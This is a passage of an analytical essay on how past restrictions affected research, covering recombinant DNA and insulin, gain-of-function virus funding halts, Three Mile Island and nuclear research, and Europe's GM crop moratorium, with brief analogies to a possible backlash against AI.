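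Work with the natural human gene required P4 containment, the strictest level, so Gilbert went abroad to find a suitable laboratory. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he recalls flying to England with "a laboratory in a kit". His group worked for a month at Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment, still under P4 containment, but failed.

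Boyer, who had founded Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson in 1976, found a way to avoid the P4 requirement. NIH's strictest limits applied to natural DNA from higher organisms, which might carry unknown viral genes. A gene that chemists had built from scratch had a known sequence and contained no unknown viral genes. In February 1977 Boyer arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, at the City of Hope hospital in southern California, to make an artificial insulin gene. Riggs later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

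Genentech announced on 6 September 1978 that it had cloned the human insulin gene, according to *How to produce ‘marketable and profitable results for the company’*, a history of an early biotech drug. Its bacteria made the two halves of the insulin molecule separately, and joining them was difficult. Gilbert called the process inefficient and thought it would work only for small genes, but it became fundamental to the biotech industry. Yi argues that another team might have cloned the gene first if Asilomar had never happened.

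The rules probably affected which team made human insulin first more than when it was made. The hardest step was getting bacteria to read the gene and make the protein. According to Gilbert, the UCSF team still could not do this with its natural rat gene in late 1978. His own team managed it that July. If the rules had let him use human DNA in the same laboratory, he might have produced human insulin at about that time, two months before Genentech. The P4 requirement alone therefore seems to have delayed human insulin very little.

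Earlier restrictions could have caused longer delays. If Gilbert's team lost all seven months of the Cambridge moratorium and the field lost all seven months of the 1974–75 halt, the total delay, including the two months for P4, would be 16 months out of the almost five years between the frog experiment and human insulin. The real figure was probably lower, because the 1974 letter did not forbid the cloning of animal genes and scientists could prepare materials while they waited. But the estimate also leaves out time lost in building laboratories and waiting for certificates. A delay of between a few months and a little over a year fits the dates best.

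Scientists obeyed the guidelines partly because a violation could ruin a career. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, broke NIH's rules by putting spliced DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had to resign as department head and lost several grants. NIH could also suspend funding on suspicion alone. It suspended the gene-splicing grants of Charles Thomas, a Harvard researcher, for five months over missing paperwork. Investigators cleared him, but by then he had moved to California.

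### Halts on virus research since 2012

The virus restrictions also began with caution among scientists. In late 2011 two journals had received papers from researchers who had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between mammals. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but did not pass from person to person. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes how the US government's biosecurity advisers first asked the journals to remove key details. But in March 2012 they backed full publication, voting 12 to 6 on the more disputed paper.

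In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both studies, had agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They kept extending the halt and ended it after a year. A month later the US government issued its first rules for funding this kind of work. An experiment had to answer an important public health question that no safer method could answer, and the virus it produced had to be one that could also evolve in nature.

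The government imposed the next halt after mistakes in its own laboratories. In 2014 federal laboratories disclosed that they had accidentally shipped live anthrax bacteria, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild strain of flu with H5N1. None of these incidents involved deliberately enhancing a virus. As with thalidomide, frightening events led to a rule that only partly matched the harm.

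On 17 October 2014 the White House suspended federal funding for work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The government did not need a new law to withdraw public money, which it also did with embryonic stem cell research. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause stopped 21 projects and that officials later exempted 10 of them. The other 11 stayed on hold for more than three years, until 19 December 2017. The pause also affected scientists overseas who relied on American grants, including Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands, whose approved studies went on hold.

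When the pause ended, proposals to create a potential pandemic pathogen needed approval from the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the funding agency. Only four proposals reached this review in seven years. The department approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third, and rejected the fourth.

Only two of the four had been frozen in 2014, which suggests that nine of the 11 stopped projects never came back in a form that needed review. The scientists may have abandoned them, redesigned them, or found that the new definition did not cover them. The amount of research lost depends heavily on which of these happened. It is also unclear how much of the relevant work was reviewed. In a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood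 the definition, or most of the relevant work bypassed the review.

Covid-19 then made the subject a national political fight. The pandemic began in Wuhan, a city whose virology institute had altered bat coronaviruses, partly with NIH money. NIH says that project could not have produced the pandemic virus. No definitive evidence yet shows whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals.

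In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend or review "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that give germs harmful new abilities. The order stopped 40 projects, almost twice as many as were stopped in 2014. All 40 were still suspended in September 2026, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so critics doubted that these projects posed a pandemic risk.

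A July 2026 policy turned much of this suspension into a permanent ban. It applies to every pathogen instead of a short list of viruses, and it ends federal funding for seven kinds of experiment. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose existing grants and access to new federal life science funding for up to five years. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. It doesn't cover privately funded work, although officials are considering ways to include that too. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the wording was so vague that the policy could prove too loose or too strict.

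The restrictions have since extended to research that does not alter viruses. In October 2026 NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but banned it from searching for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Researchers said the ban conflicted with the network's purpose.

### Why the virus restrictions keep returning

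Together, the voluntary halt and both funding suspensions have stopped some part of risky virus research for almost six of the 15 years since January 2012. The general halt on gene splicing lasted seven months, and most of the rules that replaced it were loosened within about five years.

Part of the difference is that evidence could more easily settle the fear about gene splicing. People worried that ordinary DNA might be dangerous in a new setting. Scientists could test that, and each year of work without harm made it less likely. Both sides of the debate over enhanced viruses accept that the viruses may be dangerous, but they disagree about how likely one is to escape. Lipsitch worries mainly about human error, which better equipment cannot eliminate. A good safety record is weak evidence about such a rare event. If the chance of an escape that started a pandemic were 1% a year, there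 would still be about a 74% chance of going 30 years without one.

Gene splicing also gained powerful supporters quickly. Within four years of Asilomar, scientists had used it to make human insulin, and drug companies, universities and patients stood to benefit from looser rules. The benefits of enhancing viruses are harder to see. Francis Collins, NIH's director in 2017, argued that the work helps scientists prepare for natural outbreaks, while Lipsitch said it had "done almost nothing" for preparedness. A halt on 21 or 40 projects directly harms few people, so politicians face little pressure to lift it. AI has far more users and investors to defend it than either field had, but some of its most serious risks are as hard to test safely as those of an escaped virus.

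Cook-Deegan compares gene splicing with research on human fetuses, which Congress has restricted repeatedly since 1974. Opponents of fetal research objected on moral grounds, so no experiment could change their minds, and the fight resumed whenever NIH's budget came up. The objection to virus research is about safety, but in practice evidence has done almost as little to settle it.

The virus rules have also depended on the term "gain-of-function", which people define differently. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. Epstein points out that Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant only work that needed special review. Gene splicing had a standing committee that met in public and could adjust detailed rules as knowledge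 improved. Virus research has instead had major new policies in 2013, 2014, 2017, 2024 and 2026, several of them prompted by an accident or a pandemic.

Regulation of the two fields was still moving in opposite directions in 2026. A month after the new restrictions on pathogens, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the nearly 50-year-old gene-splicing guidelines with a policy that would cover all biological hazards but remove "red tape for low-risk research".

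## Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

The restrictions on gene splicing and virus research applied directly to experiments. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American utilities started no new reactors for a generation, although no law banned reactor research. Klee and other forecasters use the accident as a model for how a backlash could halt AI. The analogy works only if the accident caused the halt and the halt affected research as well as construction.

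### A small release and a large reaction

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures and operator errors at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania caused the reactor to lose cooling water, and its core partly melted. It was the most serious accident in American commercial nuclear power. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the small release of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

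The accident exposed about two million people to an average dose of roughly 1 millirem, according to NRC figures quoted in Memorial University's *Radiation Exposure & Dosimetry at Three Mile Island Accident*. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) note in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* that a sudden dose of 100,000 millirem should raise a person's risk of fatal cancer by five percentage points. If risk is proportional to dose, an assumption that may overstate the risk at such low doses, the release would cause about one extra cancer death among the two million. Pennsylvania tracked more than 30,000 nearby residents for 18 years and found no unusual health trends, according to the American Nuclear Society, a professional body for the field.

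The public reaction was far out of proportion to the measured harm. Just before the accident, Americans favoured building more nuclear plants by 53% to 29% in a poll reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy 1945-1985*. Afterwards, opponents became a majority for the first time. Tens of thousands of people marched in Washington that May, several times as many as in the protest in *AI 2027*. President Carter had wanted faster licensing in March, but by April he was calling nuclear power a last resort.

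Most of this hostility was towards new plants. In the mid-1980s about 60% of Americans opposed building more, but 54% thought the country should still use nuclear energy.

### Orders had already dried up

The nuclear industry's decline began before the accident at Three Mile Island, although the nearly 100 reactor orders that utilities cancelled afterwards make the accident look like the obvious cause (Brookings, *Three Strikes and Out*, 2016). New construction permits peaked at 23 in 1974. Utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, according to Koomey and Hultman's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011).

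Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate in *Three Mile Island* that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. According to the Wilson Quarterly's count, utilities cancelled 40 orders in the four years before the accident and 61 in roughly the six years after it, or about ten a year in both periods.

Weak demand explains much of this. Electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in a decade. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, growth slowed to around 3%. Utilities normally aim for 15–20% more capacity than they need at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed above 30% until at least 1984. Utilities with that much spare capacity had little reason to order plants that would take years to build.

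The accident had a stronger effect on plants already under construction. Poberejsky and Gex count three reactors that utilities abandoned during construction before 1979 and 32 between 1980 and 1984. Of the 94 reactors under construction when the accident happened, utilities finished 52 and cancelled 42. Abandoning a half-built plant wastes far more money than cancelling an order on paper, so cancellations became more expensive even though their yearly total stayed steady.

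Even this change had other possible causes. Interest rates reached about 20% around the time of the accident, and the surplus of power plants was still growing. Koomey and Hultman accept that new safety rules delayed some reactors and raised their costs, but doubt that utilities would have ordered more reactors without the accident.

The timing weakens the case for blaming the accident more than the case for blaming public opposition. The anti-nuclear movement was active well before 1979, and the regulator's quality standards became steadily more specific during the 1970s. So an older backlash may have created some of the pressure that made utilities cancel early orders.

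### How much did regulation raise costs?

A new safety rule is most expensive when it comes during construction. Engineers must redraw plans, workers may have to remove finished pipes or concrete, and inspectors have to check the replacement. American builders were especially exposed to these costs because they started some reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete.

Delay also increases the interest a utility pays. Suppose a utility spreads its spending on a plant evenly over the construction period and borrows at 10%. Interest adds about 30% to the cost if construction takes five years and about 70% if it takes ten. At 15%, the ten-year plant costs more than twice what the utility spent to build it. So a rule that requires little extra material can still be ruinous if it stops work for long enough, particularly when interest rates are high.

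*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed breakdown of these costs. It tracks the estimated cost of one standard type of plant from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72% of the increase. The reactor design stayed the same, so better hardware cannot explain most of the rise.

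They also studied the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel workers installed per hour fell by 40%, and the amount of concrete fell by 50%. The sharpest drop came between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident. But in a survey, workers blamed many delays on ordinary bad management, such as missing tools, crowded work areas and crews scheduled to work in the same place.

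Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the rise in containment costs between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and procedures interfering directly with construction. Regulation's true share could be higher, because safety concerns also influenced design changes and other slowdowns that they counted separately. The figure is hard to extend to a whole plant, since the containment costs they studied were only 3–4% of the total in 1976 and 1987.

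Advocates of nuclear power tend to put more weight on regulation. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Double Symbolism of the Three Mile Island Restart* blames many new NRC rules for sharply rising costs and the end of construction. The free-market think tank AIER (2026) also criticises regulators, but it lists other causes that predate the accident. Government subsidies encouraged companies to build larger plants in many different designs, and manufacturers attracted customers with performance guarantees that they dropped after losing money.

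Koomey and Hultman note that France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays, without an accident like Three Mile Island. But some countries did better than the United States. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research showing that French costs fell when the same firm built the same model repeatedly, and that Japanese costs stayed stable between 1980 and 2011, partly because of supportive national policies. South Korea, China and Japan have built reactors faster than the global median since 1990, although few independently checked cost figures are available.

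Repeating a reactor design did little to lower costs in the United States. For three of the four designs that American utilities built most often, the first plant was the cheapest, and for the fourth it was among the cheapest. Plants that shared a reactor design still differed in their sites and in the rest of the plant, so American builders may never have achieved the kind of repetition that helped in France.

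Poberejsky and Gex tried to measure the accident's total effect by building a "synthetic" United States from the records of other countries. It had 284 reactors in 2020, compared with 96 in reality, and they attribute the gap to the accident. Their estimate almost certainly overstates the effect. They reject Belgium, Spain and Sweden as comparisons because those countries also cut back on construction, which leaves mainly countries that kept building. The estimate also includes the effects of anything else that set the United States apart after 1979, such as its surplus of power plants and a 1978 law that opened electricity generation to competition.

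### What happened to reactor research

Research funding did not fall with reactor orders at first. The federal budget for breeder reactors, which are designed to produce more fuel than they use, rose from $643 million in 1973 to $1.69 billion in 1977 (in 2005 dollars), according to Dooley (2008) in *U.S. Federal Investments in Energy R&D*. The government was worried about imported oil, so it kept funding new reactor designs while utilities cancelled orders for existing ones.

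American spending on nuclear research peaked in 1979 at nearly $6 billion in 2022 dollars, according to budget data in Poberejsky and Gex's paper. Research on fission, the process used in today's nuclear power plants, then almost disappeared. The table compares its fall with that of research on fusion, a still experimental source of nuclear energy, and with federal research on all energy technologies, as reported in Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation's needs*.

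| Federal research | Late 1970s | Late 1990s | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission (2022 dollars) | about $4 billion | about $30 million | under 1% |
| Fusion (2022 dollars) | $1.6 billion | $0.4 billion | 25% |
| All energy technologies (2020 dollars) | $9.9 billion | $1.9 billion | 19% |

Much of the decline came from broader cuts to energy research. The Reagan administration thought private companies should pay to develop most energy technologies, and it cut solar and synthetic fuel projects too. If funding for fission research had fallen only as far as funding for energy research in general, it would still have been nearly $800 million a year. It was much lower, so something specific to fission must explain the difference.

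Public opposition is one possible explanation. Dooley suggests another, that the government may have seen less need to pay for developing ordinary reactors because they already worked and companies already sold them. Fusion, which had no product to sell, kept more of its funding. By 1998, according to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023), the Department of Energy was spending essentially nothing on reactor technology apart from about $12 million for university reactors.

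It is less clear how much this slowed technical progress. Poberejsky and Gex report that patents fell from about 250 a year to 30 after 1979, but those patents concern energy and radiation from radioactive sources. Patents on nuclear reactors are in a separate category, which had no comparable drop. American doctorates in nuclear engineering also stayed at about 104 a year from 1975 to 1999, so young researchers did not abandon the field.

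The average capacity of new reactors grew from 100 megawatts to 1,000 between 1960 and 1980, then stayed there for about thirty years. This suggests a slowdown, but reactors also stopped getting larger in other countries, including some that kept building them. They may simply have reached the size beyond which larger reactors no longer saved money.

Meanwhile, existing plants improved. The average American reactor produced about 60% of its maximum output until 1985 and about 90% by 2000, so the same reactor generated about 50% more electricity. The improvement came from running old designs better, while work on new designs lost most of its public funding.

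### Why Congress cancelled the breeder

The largest project canceled was the Clinch River Breeder Reactor, a demonstration plant planned for Tennessee. Breeders turn the common form of uranium into plutonium, which can be used as fuel. In the 1940s, physicists thought uranium was too scarce to power many ordinary reactors. Officials later expected the United States to have 1,000 reactors by 2000, which would have made breeders essential.

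Carter tried to cancel the Clinch River breeder reactor in 1977, two years before the accident at Three Mile Island. GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors, lists his reasons as the spread of nuclear weapons, a reduced need for breeders, and the project's outdated design, small size and high cost. Breeders produce plutonium, which can be used in bombs, and Carter did not want other countries to copy the technology. Congress kept funding the project anyway until four years after the accident.

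Cost and politics ended the Clinch River breeder reactor project. Sokolski (2019), who opposed the project as a Senate aide, describes the campaign against it in *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor*. The original cost estimate was $400 million, and later projections were 20 times as high. Conservative groups that had supported the reactor turned against it, and an executive at a company that made ordinary reactors secretly helped the project's opponents because he feared that the subsidies would spread to the whole industry. In 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 against further funding.

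Safety mattered too, though not because of Three Mile Island. The Department of Energy had filmed a test in which liquid sodium, the planned coolant, made concrete explode. The film alarmed congressional staff who supported the project when officials showed it to them privately, and Sokolski says several members changed their votes after hearing about it.

Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel (2009), in *Fast Reactor Development in the United States*, similarly think that concerns about safety contributed to the end of the whole breeder programme, but that concerns about weapons and poor economics mattered more. Cochran worked for an environmental group, so he had no obvious reason to play down public fears about safety. Britain, France, Germany and Japan no longer operate commercial-sized breeders either, which also supports the economic explanation.

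Public opposition may still have hurt the breeder indirectly. To the extent that it discouraged utilities from building ordinary reactors, it also removed the main reason to develop the breeder, which was the expected shortage of uranium. By 2000 the United States had 103 reactors instead of 1,000, so a given supply of uranium would last about ten times as long. New discoveries added to the surplus. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinch River*, written during the debate, reported that known and potential American reserves had doubled and that stockpiles would take fifteen years to reduce to normal levels.

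Smaller projects lasted longer. After 1983, researchers in Idaho used an older experimental breeder to develop the Integral Fast Reactor, which would recycle its own fuel. In 1993, President Clinton told Congress that the country no longer needed nuclear power research. No American utility had ordered a reactor since 1978, so the research had no obvious customer to argue for it. The Idaho programme ended in 1994, fifteen years after the accident.

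Lost sales could affect AI research faster, because private companies fund most of it. But utilities gave up on reactors when they already had too much capacity. If an AI accident happened while demand was growing rapidly, companies would have much stronger reasons to continue than the utilities had, and politicians would have more supporters of the technology to satisfy.

### A revival after four decades

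Federal reactor research began to recover in the late 1990s, but the money produced few results. Between 1998 and 2015, the Department of Energy spent $2 billion on advanced reactors and fuels, divided among a dozen technologies. A study summarised by the American Institute of Physics estimated that designing and licensing just one advanced reactor would cost $1 billion, and a full-scale demonstration another $4–13 billion.

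A separate programme helped Westinghouse prepare the AP1000, a safer version of the ordinary reactor that requires operators to do less in an emergency. In 2012 the NRC licensed two for the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first new reactors it had authorised since the 1970s. But after the long halt, the United States could no longer build reactors cheaply. By 2020 the estimated cost of the Vogtle pair had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion. Another AP1000 project, in South Carolina, collapsed in 2017 after its owners had spent $9 billion. China built four AP1000s.

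Congress has since provided much larger sums for demonstrations. *The Case for the Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program* (2025), from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports new reactors, reports that the 2021 infrastructure law provided $2.47 billion for two commercial-scale projects, by X-Energy and TerraPower, with private investors matching the federal money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

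Demand has also changed. Three Mile Island's undamaged Unit 1 returned to service in 1985 and ran until 2019, when low gas prices and slow growth in electricity use were driving nuclear plants out of business, as Physics Today explains. In September 2024 its owner announced that it would restart the reactor and sell the power to Microsoft for its data centres.

The length of the slowdown therefore depends on how it is measured. The gap in construction permits lasted 33 years. Fission research reached its lowest point about two decades after the accident, and the Department of Energy's inflation-adjusted nuclear budget was still well below its 1979 level in 2021. Restarting an existing reactor is the quickest way to meet the new demand, because it needs neither a new design nor workers who know how to build a reactor.

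## Genetically modified crops in Europe

Unlike opponents of nuclear power, opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe had no major accident to point to, yet in the late 1990s they helped to stop all new approvals for more than five years. GM crops contain genes that scientists have added or altered, most often to help the plant survive a weedkiller or resist insects. There was little evidence that they caused harm. In 1999 laboratory tests at Cornell University showed that one GM maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars, but the next year a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the safety of the GM foods then on sale.

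### How the opposition grew

GM food reached Europe at a bad time. After years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted in March 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease. Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight* names this episode as the main reason science "has taken a beating in Europe". A few months after this admission, American farmers harvested their first GM soybeans and shipped some to Europe.

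The new GM soybeans made up only about 2% of the American crop, and the EU had approved them. But they were mixed with ordinary soybeans, an ingredient in more than half of all processed foods, so shoppers could not avoid them. Retailers demanded that the Americans keep the two kinds separate, according to *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations. Unilever's German division cancelled an order for 650,000 tonnes. The British frozen-food chain Iceland, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, then announced products without GM soy, and Sainsbury's and other supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own brands. In 1998 Monsanto, the main American supplier of GM seed, spent $1.6 million on advertising in Britain and France. The share of British consumers with a negative view of GM food rose from 44% to 51% during the campaign.

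Mad cow disease explains only part of this hostility. In a 1995 survey, before the British announcement, 85% of Swedes and 57% of Germans already called genetic engineering a serious health hazard, against 21% of Americans. The crisis may have mattered mainly because it discredited the officials who would otherwise have reassured people. The political scientists Lynch and Vogel called the crisis a "political window" for opponents of new food technology, Just Food reported.

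The share of Europeans who expected biotechnology to improve their lives fell from 50% in 1991 to 41% in 1999, then recovered to 52% by 2005, according to Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006, *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005*). Support for GM food did not recover in the same way. The table shows the percentage who supported it in five countries. It counts only people who held one of three common, consistent sets of views, about half of those asked in 2005.

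| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 80 | 70 | 74 | 74 |
| United Kingdom | 67 | 47 | 63 | 48 |
| Germany | 56 | 49 | 48 | 30 |
| France | 54 | 35 | 30 | 29 |
| Greece | 49 | 19 | 24 | 12 |

Europeans had therefore not turned against science, or even genetics. They approved of gene therapy, although they thought it risky, because they could see what it was for. The first GM crops mainly saved farmers money, so shoppers had little reason to accept any risk.

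Some activists went further and destroyed field trials, where researchers test how new plants grow outdoors. In *How to eat an idea*, a plant scientist recalls seeing vandalised trials at Rothamsted, a British research station, in the late 1990s. *“Interactive Technology Assessment” and Beyond* recounts how 65 activists uprooted a public trial of GM grapevines at Colmar, France, in August 2010. They did so even though the researchers had run the trial with a local committee that included opponents of GM crops.

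### The halt on new approvals

Under a 1990 directive, a company that wanted to run a field trial applied to the country hosting it. Selling a GM crop was harder, because every member state could object. The EU granted its last approval in October 1998. In June 1999 ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to suspend new applications until the EU had stricter rules on safety, labelling and tracing (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004, *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*). Those five countries had enough votes to block any approval. No law imposed this moratorium. It applied only to sales, so scientists could still apply to run trials.

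Europe does not seem to have restricted GM crops to protect its farmers from American competition. It grew few soybeans, and restrictions on imports made animal feed more expensive. European companies such as Novartis and Zeneca had developed many of the GM crops that they now could not sell in Europe. The French government had been one of the technology's strongest supporters until the public turned against GM crops.

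The halt ended in 2004, when the EU introduced mandatory labelling and tracing. The labels applied even to refined products in which no test could detect the modification. They were supposed to let shoppers choose, but supermarkets preferred to avoid GM ingredients. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* reports that almost no labelled GM food reached the shelves in most EU countries. Gaskell and colleagues found that the new rules had done little to ease public concern.

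GM planting barely grew in Europe. France had 21,200 hectares of GM maize in 2007 but banned GM cultivation by law in 2014, according to *The history of GM crops in Italy*. In 2015 the EU let each country opt out of growing EU-approved GM crops. Ichim (2020), in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, counts eleven countries that kept cultivation legal, but only Spain and Portugal grew GM crops in 2018, on 120,990 hectares, or 0.06% of the world's GM area. Farmers in Romania, Slovakia and the Czech Republic had stopped voluntarily, partly because the one available crop, an insect-resistant maize, earned them too little profit.

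Europe kept importing GM crops, mostly to feed animals. By 2018 it had issued 100 approvals for feed and 99 for food but only three for cultivation, so livestock farmers could import feed made from GM crops that European farmers were not allowed to grow.

### Field trials after 1998

Trials remained legal under the moratorium, but companies largely stopped requesting them. Requests fell from a peak of 254 in 1998 to 61 in 2001, a drop of 76%. GMWatch's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003), a repost of a *Nature Biotechnology* article, gives an estimate of 33 for 2002, which would make the drop 87%. American trials stayed between 900 and 1,100 a year.

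The American and European figures can't be compared directly, because American researchers had to file a notice for every year of a trial, while one European request covered 2.6 years on average. Multiplying the European figures by 2.6 gives about 660 trial-years in 1998 and 160 in 2001. By this rough measure, European activity fell from about two-thirds of the American level to one-sixth in three years.

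Developers need trials for research, to learn whether an inserted gene remains stable outdoors and how the plant affects its surroundings. But many trials also serve to win market approval, and a company that cannot expect approval has little reason to pay for them. Some of the fall in trials may therefore reflect a drop in paperwork and safety testing more than a loss of inventions.

Laboratory work in Europe held up better than outdoor trials. About 11% of European laboratory projects aimed to make plants produce medicines or other health-related compounds, but such plants accounted for only 16 European trial requests in the decade to 2001. By mid-2002, American regulators had issued 198 permits or acknowledgements for these plants, covering 315 outdoor trials, most of them since 1999.

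Requests for field trials recovered only partly after the moratorium ended. Ichim counts 868 between late 2002 and 2018, about half the 1,687 of the previous decade. By the last five of those years, requests were down to about ten a year, which he describes as an 89% fall over eight years. That implies about 90 a year before the second decline, well above the 2002 low but only about a third of the 1998 peak. CORDIS's *Strong decrease in field trials with genetically modified plants in the EU*, a summary of the Commission's research, had predicted "another surge in field tests" once the new directive was in force.

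### The Joint Research Centre survey

The best evidence for why field trials fell is a 2003 report by Lheureux and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Between February and April 2002, they surveyed companies, universities and public institutes that worked on GM plants. According to the Commission statement in Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003), 39% of respondents, and 61% of those in the private sector, had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years.

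Carrell (2003), in *Mass exodus of Europe's biotech companies from GM crops*, breaks down the overall 39% by type of organisation: 68% of large biotech firms had dropped projects, compared with 25% of university institutes and 22% of other research institutes. These percentages imply that only about two-fifths of the respondents were private, yet large companies alone ran 65% of European field trials. If respondents were weighted by the number of trials they ran, the share that had dropped projects would be well above 39%.

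About 22% of respondents named the unclear legal situation as their main reason, making it the most common answer, according to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*. Low public acceptance and an uncertain market came next. Public institutes tended to cite a lack of money and doubts about whether the science would work. Joyce Tait, who studied innovation at Edinburgh University, thought politics had affected funding too, because the Commission was reluctant to propose GM research that the European Parliament would have to approve.

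The survey has several weaknesses. It counted organisations that had cancelled any project, so a company that dropped one project out of fifty counted the same as one that closed its whole programme. Companies also routinely abandon projects, and without a matching survey of American firms nobody can say how far 61% exceeded the normal rate. The respondents also wanted looser rules, which gave them a reason to blame the law.

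The three main reasons are also hard to separate. The law was unclear because ministers were responding to public opposition, and the market was uncertain partly because supermarkets had already refused GM ingredients. Even if ministers had approved every pending crop in 1999, many companies would still have struggled to sell food made from them. The moratorium probably did more damage to animal feed crops, which had willing buyers, than to food crops.

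Despite these problems, the survey and the trial records both support the conclusion that a rule on deployment cut research within about three years by reducing expected sales. Lost reactor orders may have cut nuclear power research in the same way.

### Where the research went

The Commission's statement says that large companies had moved research, field trials and sales outside the EU, while small and medium-sized firms had stopped innovative work on GM plants. Menrad, who co-wrote the report, told the NZ Herald that more companies would probably leave the longer the moratorium lasted. Monsanto closed its British cereal business in October 2003, according to GMWatch's *No wonder Monsanto is leaving the country*, though the closure may have had ordinary commercial reasons. Tait expected early-stage research to leave too, especially where staff faced "public hostility over what they do for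 a living".

The United States was the obvious destination. American farmers had increased their GM acreage fifteenfold between 1996 and 1998, and US regulators had approved about fifty GM crops, compared with nine in the EU. China already had the largest plant biotechnology research capacity outside the United States, and by 2002 GM varieties covered 51% of its cotton area. Trials were also increasing in many other countries in Asia, Africa and South America.

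American trials stayed at around 1,000 a year. If all the European work had moved to the United States, they should have risen by several hundred, so either the work went elsewhere or much of it ended. On the adjusted figures, the combined European and American total fell by 30%, from about 1,660 trial-years to 1,160. As an estimate of the loss to world research, this is on the high side, because it leaves out China and every other country where trials were growing, and because some of the lost European trials would have repeated tests already done in America.

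The largest uses of GM technology show little sign of a worldwide slowdown, with the global area of GM crops more than tripling from 58.7 million hectares in 2002 to 191.7 million in 2018. But area measures deployment, which can grow without new inventions. Europe had also been at the forefront of GM crop research, according to *Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory framework for plant genome editing*, so its withdrawal may have slowed research more than its share of trials suggests.

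The backlash may have slowed the development of some GM crops everywhere. McDonald's, Frito-Lay and the chip maker McCain announced that they would not buy GM ingredients, even though American regulators allowed them. A company thinking of developing a GM potato then had fewer potential customers on both sides of the Atlantic. Crops with better nutrition or other changes in quality also made up a smaller share of European trials after 1995, but their share fell in the United States too. Technical difficulty and high costs must explain some of the decline.

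Most of the evidence therefore suggests that Europe's share of plant research fell sharply, and that the world as a whole lost less, though that loss has not been measured. Research could move because other large countries wanted it and had farmers ready to buy the results. Conditions would be similar in a European backlash against AI, as long as the United States and China kept building AI systems.

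### Gene editing and the 2026 law

The dispute then spread to newer gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, which can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from another species. EU law had long exempted plants bred by mutagenesis, which traditionally meant using radiation or chemicals to cause random changes in DNA, from its rules on GM crops. Nine French organisations challenged the sale of weedkiller-tolerant oilseed rape produced by mutagenesis, and the case went to the Court of Justice of the EU. On 25 July 2018 the court ruled that gene-edited plants had to go through the same approval process as GM crops.

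Companies reacted much as they had after 1999. *Potential, Challenges, and Threats for the Application of New Breeding Techniques* reports a survey of 62 plant breeders by the trade association Euroseeds, in which about 40% of the small and medium-sized firms and 33% of the large ones had stopped or reduced their work on new breeding techniques. All the large firms with major markets elsewhere shifted product development towards those markets. Research that used gene editing only to discover what genes do was much less affected, because it produced nothing that needed approval. European Biotechnology's *CJEU ruling triggers exodus of EU plant research* reports that the Dutch company HZPR, the largest trader in seed potatoes, decided to move its CRISPR research out of the EU.

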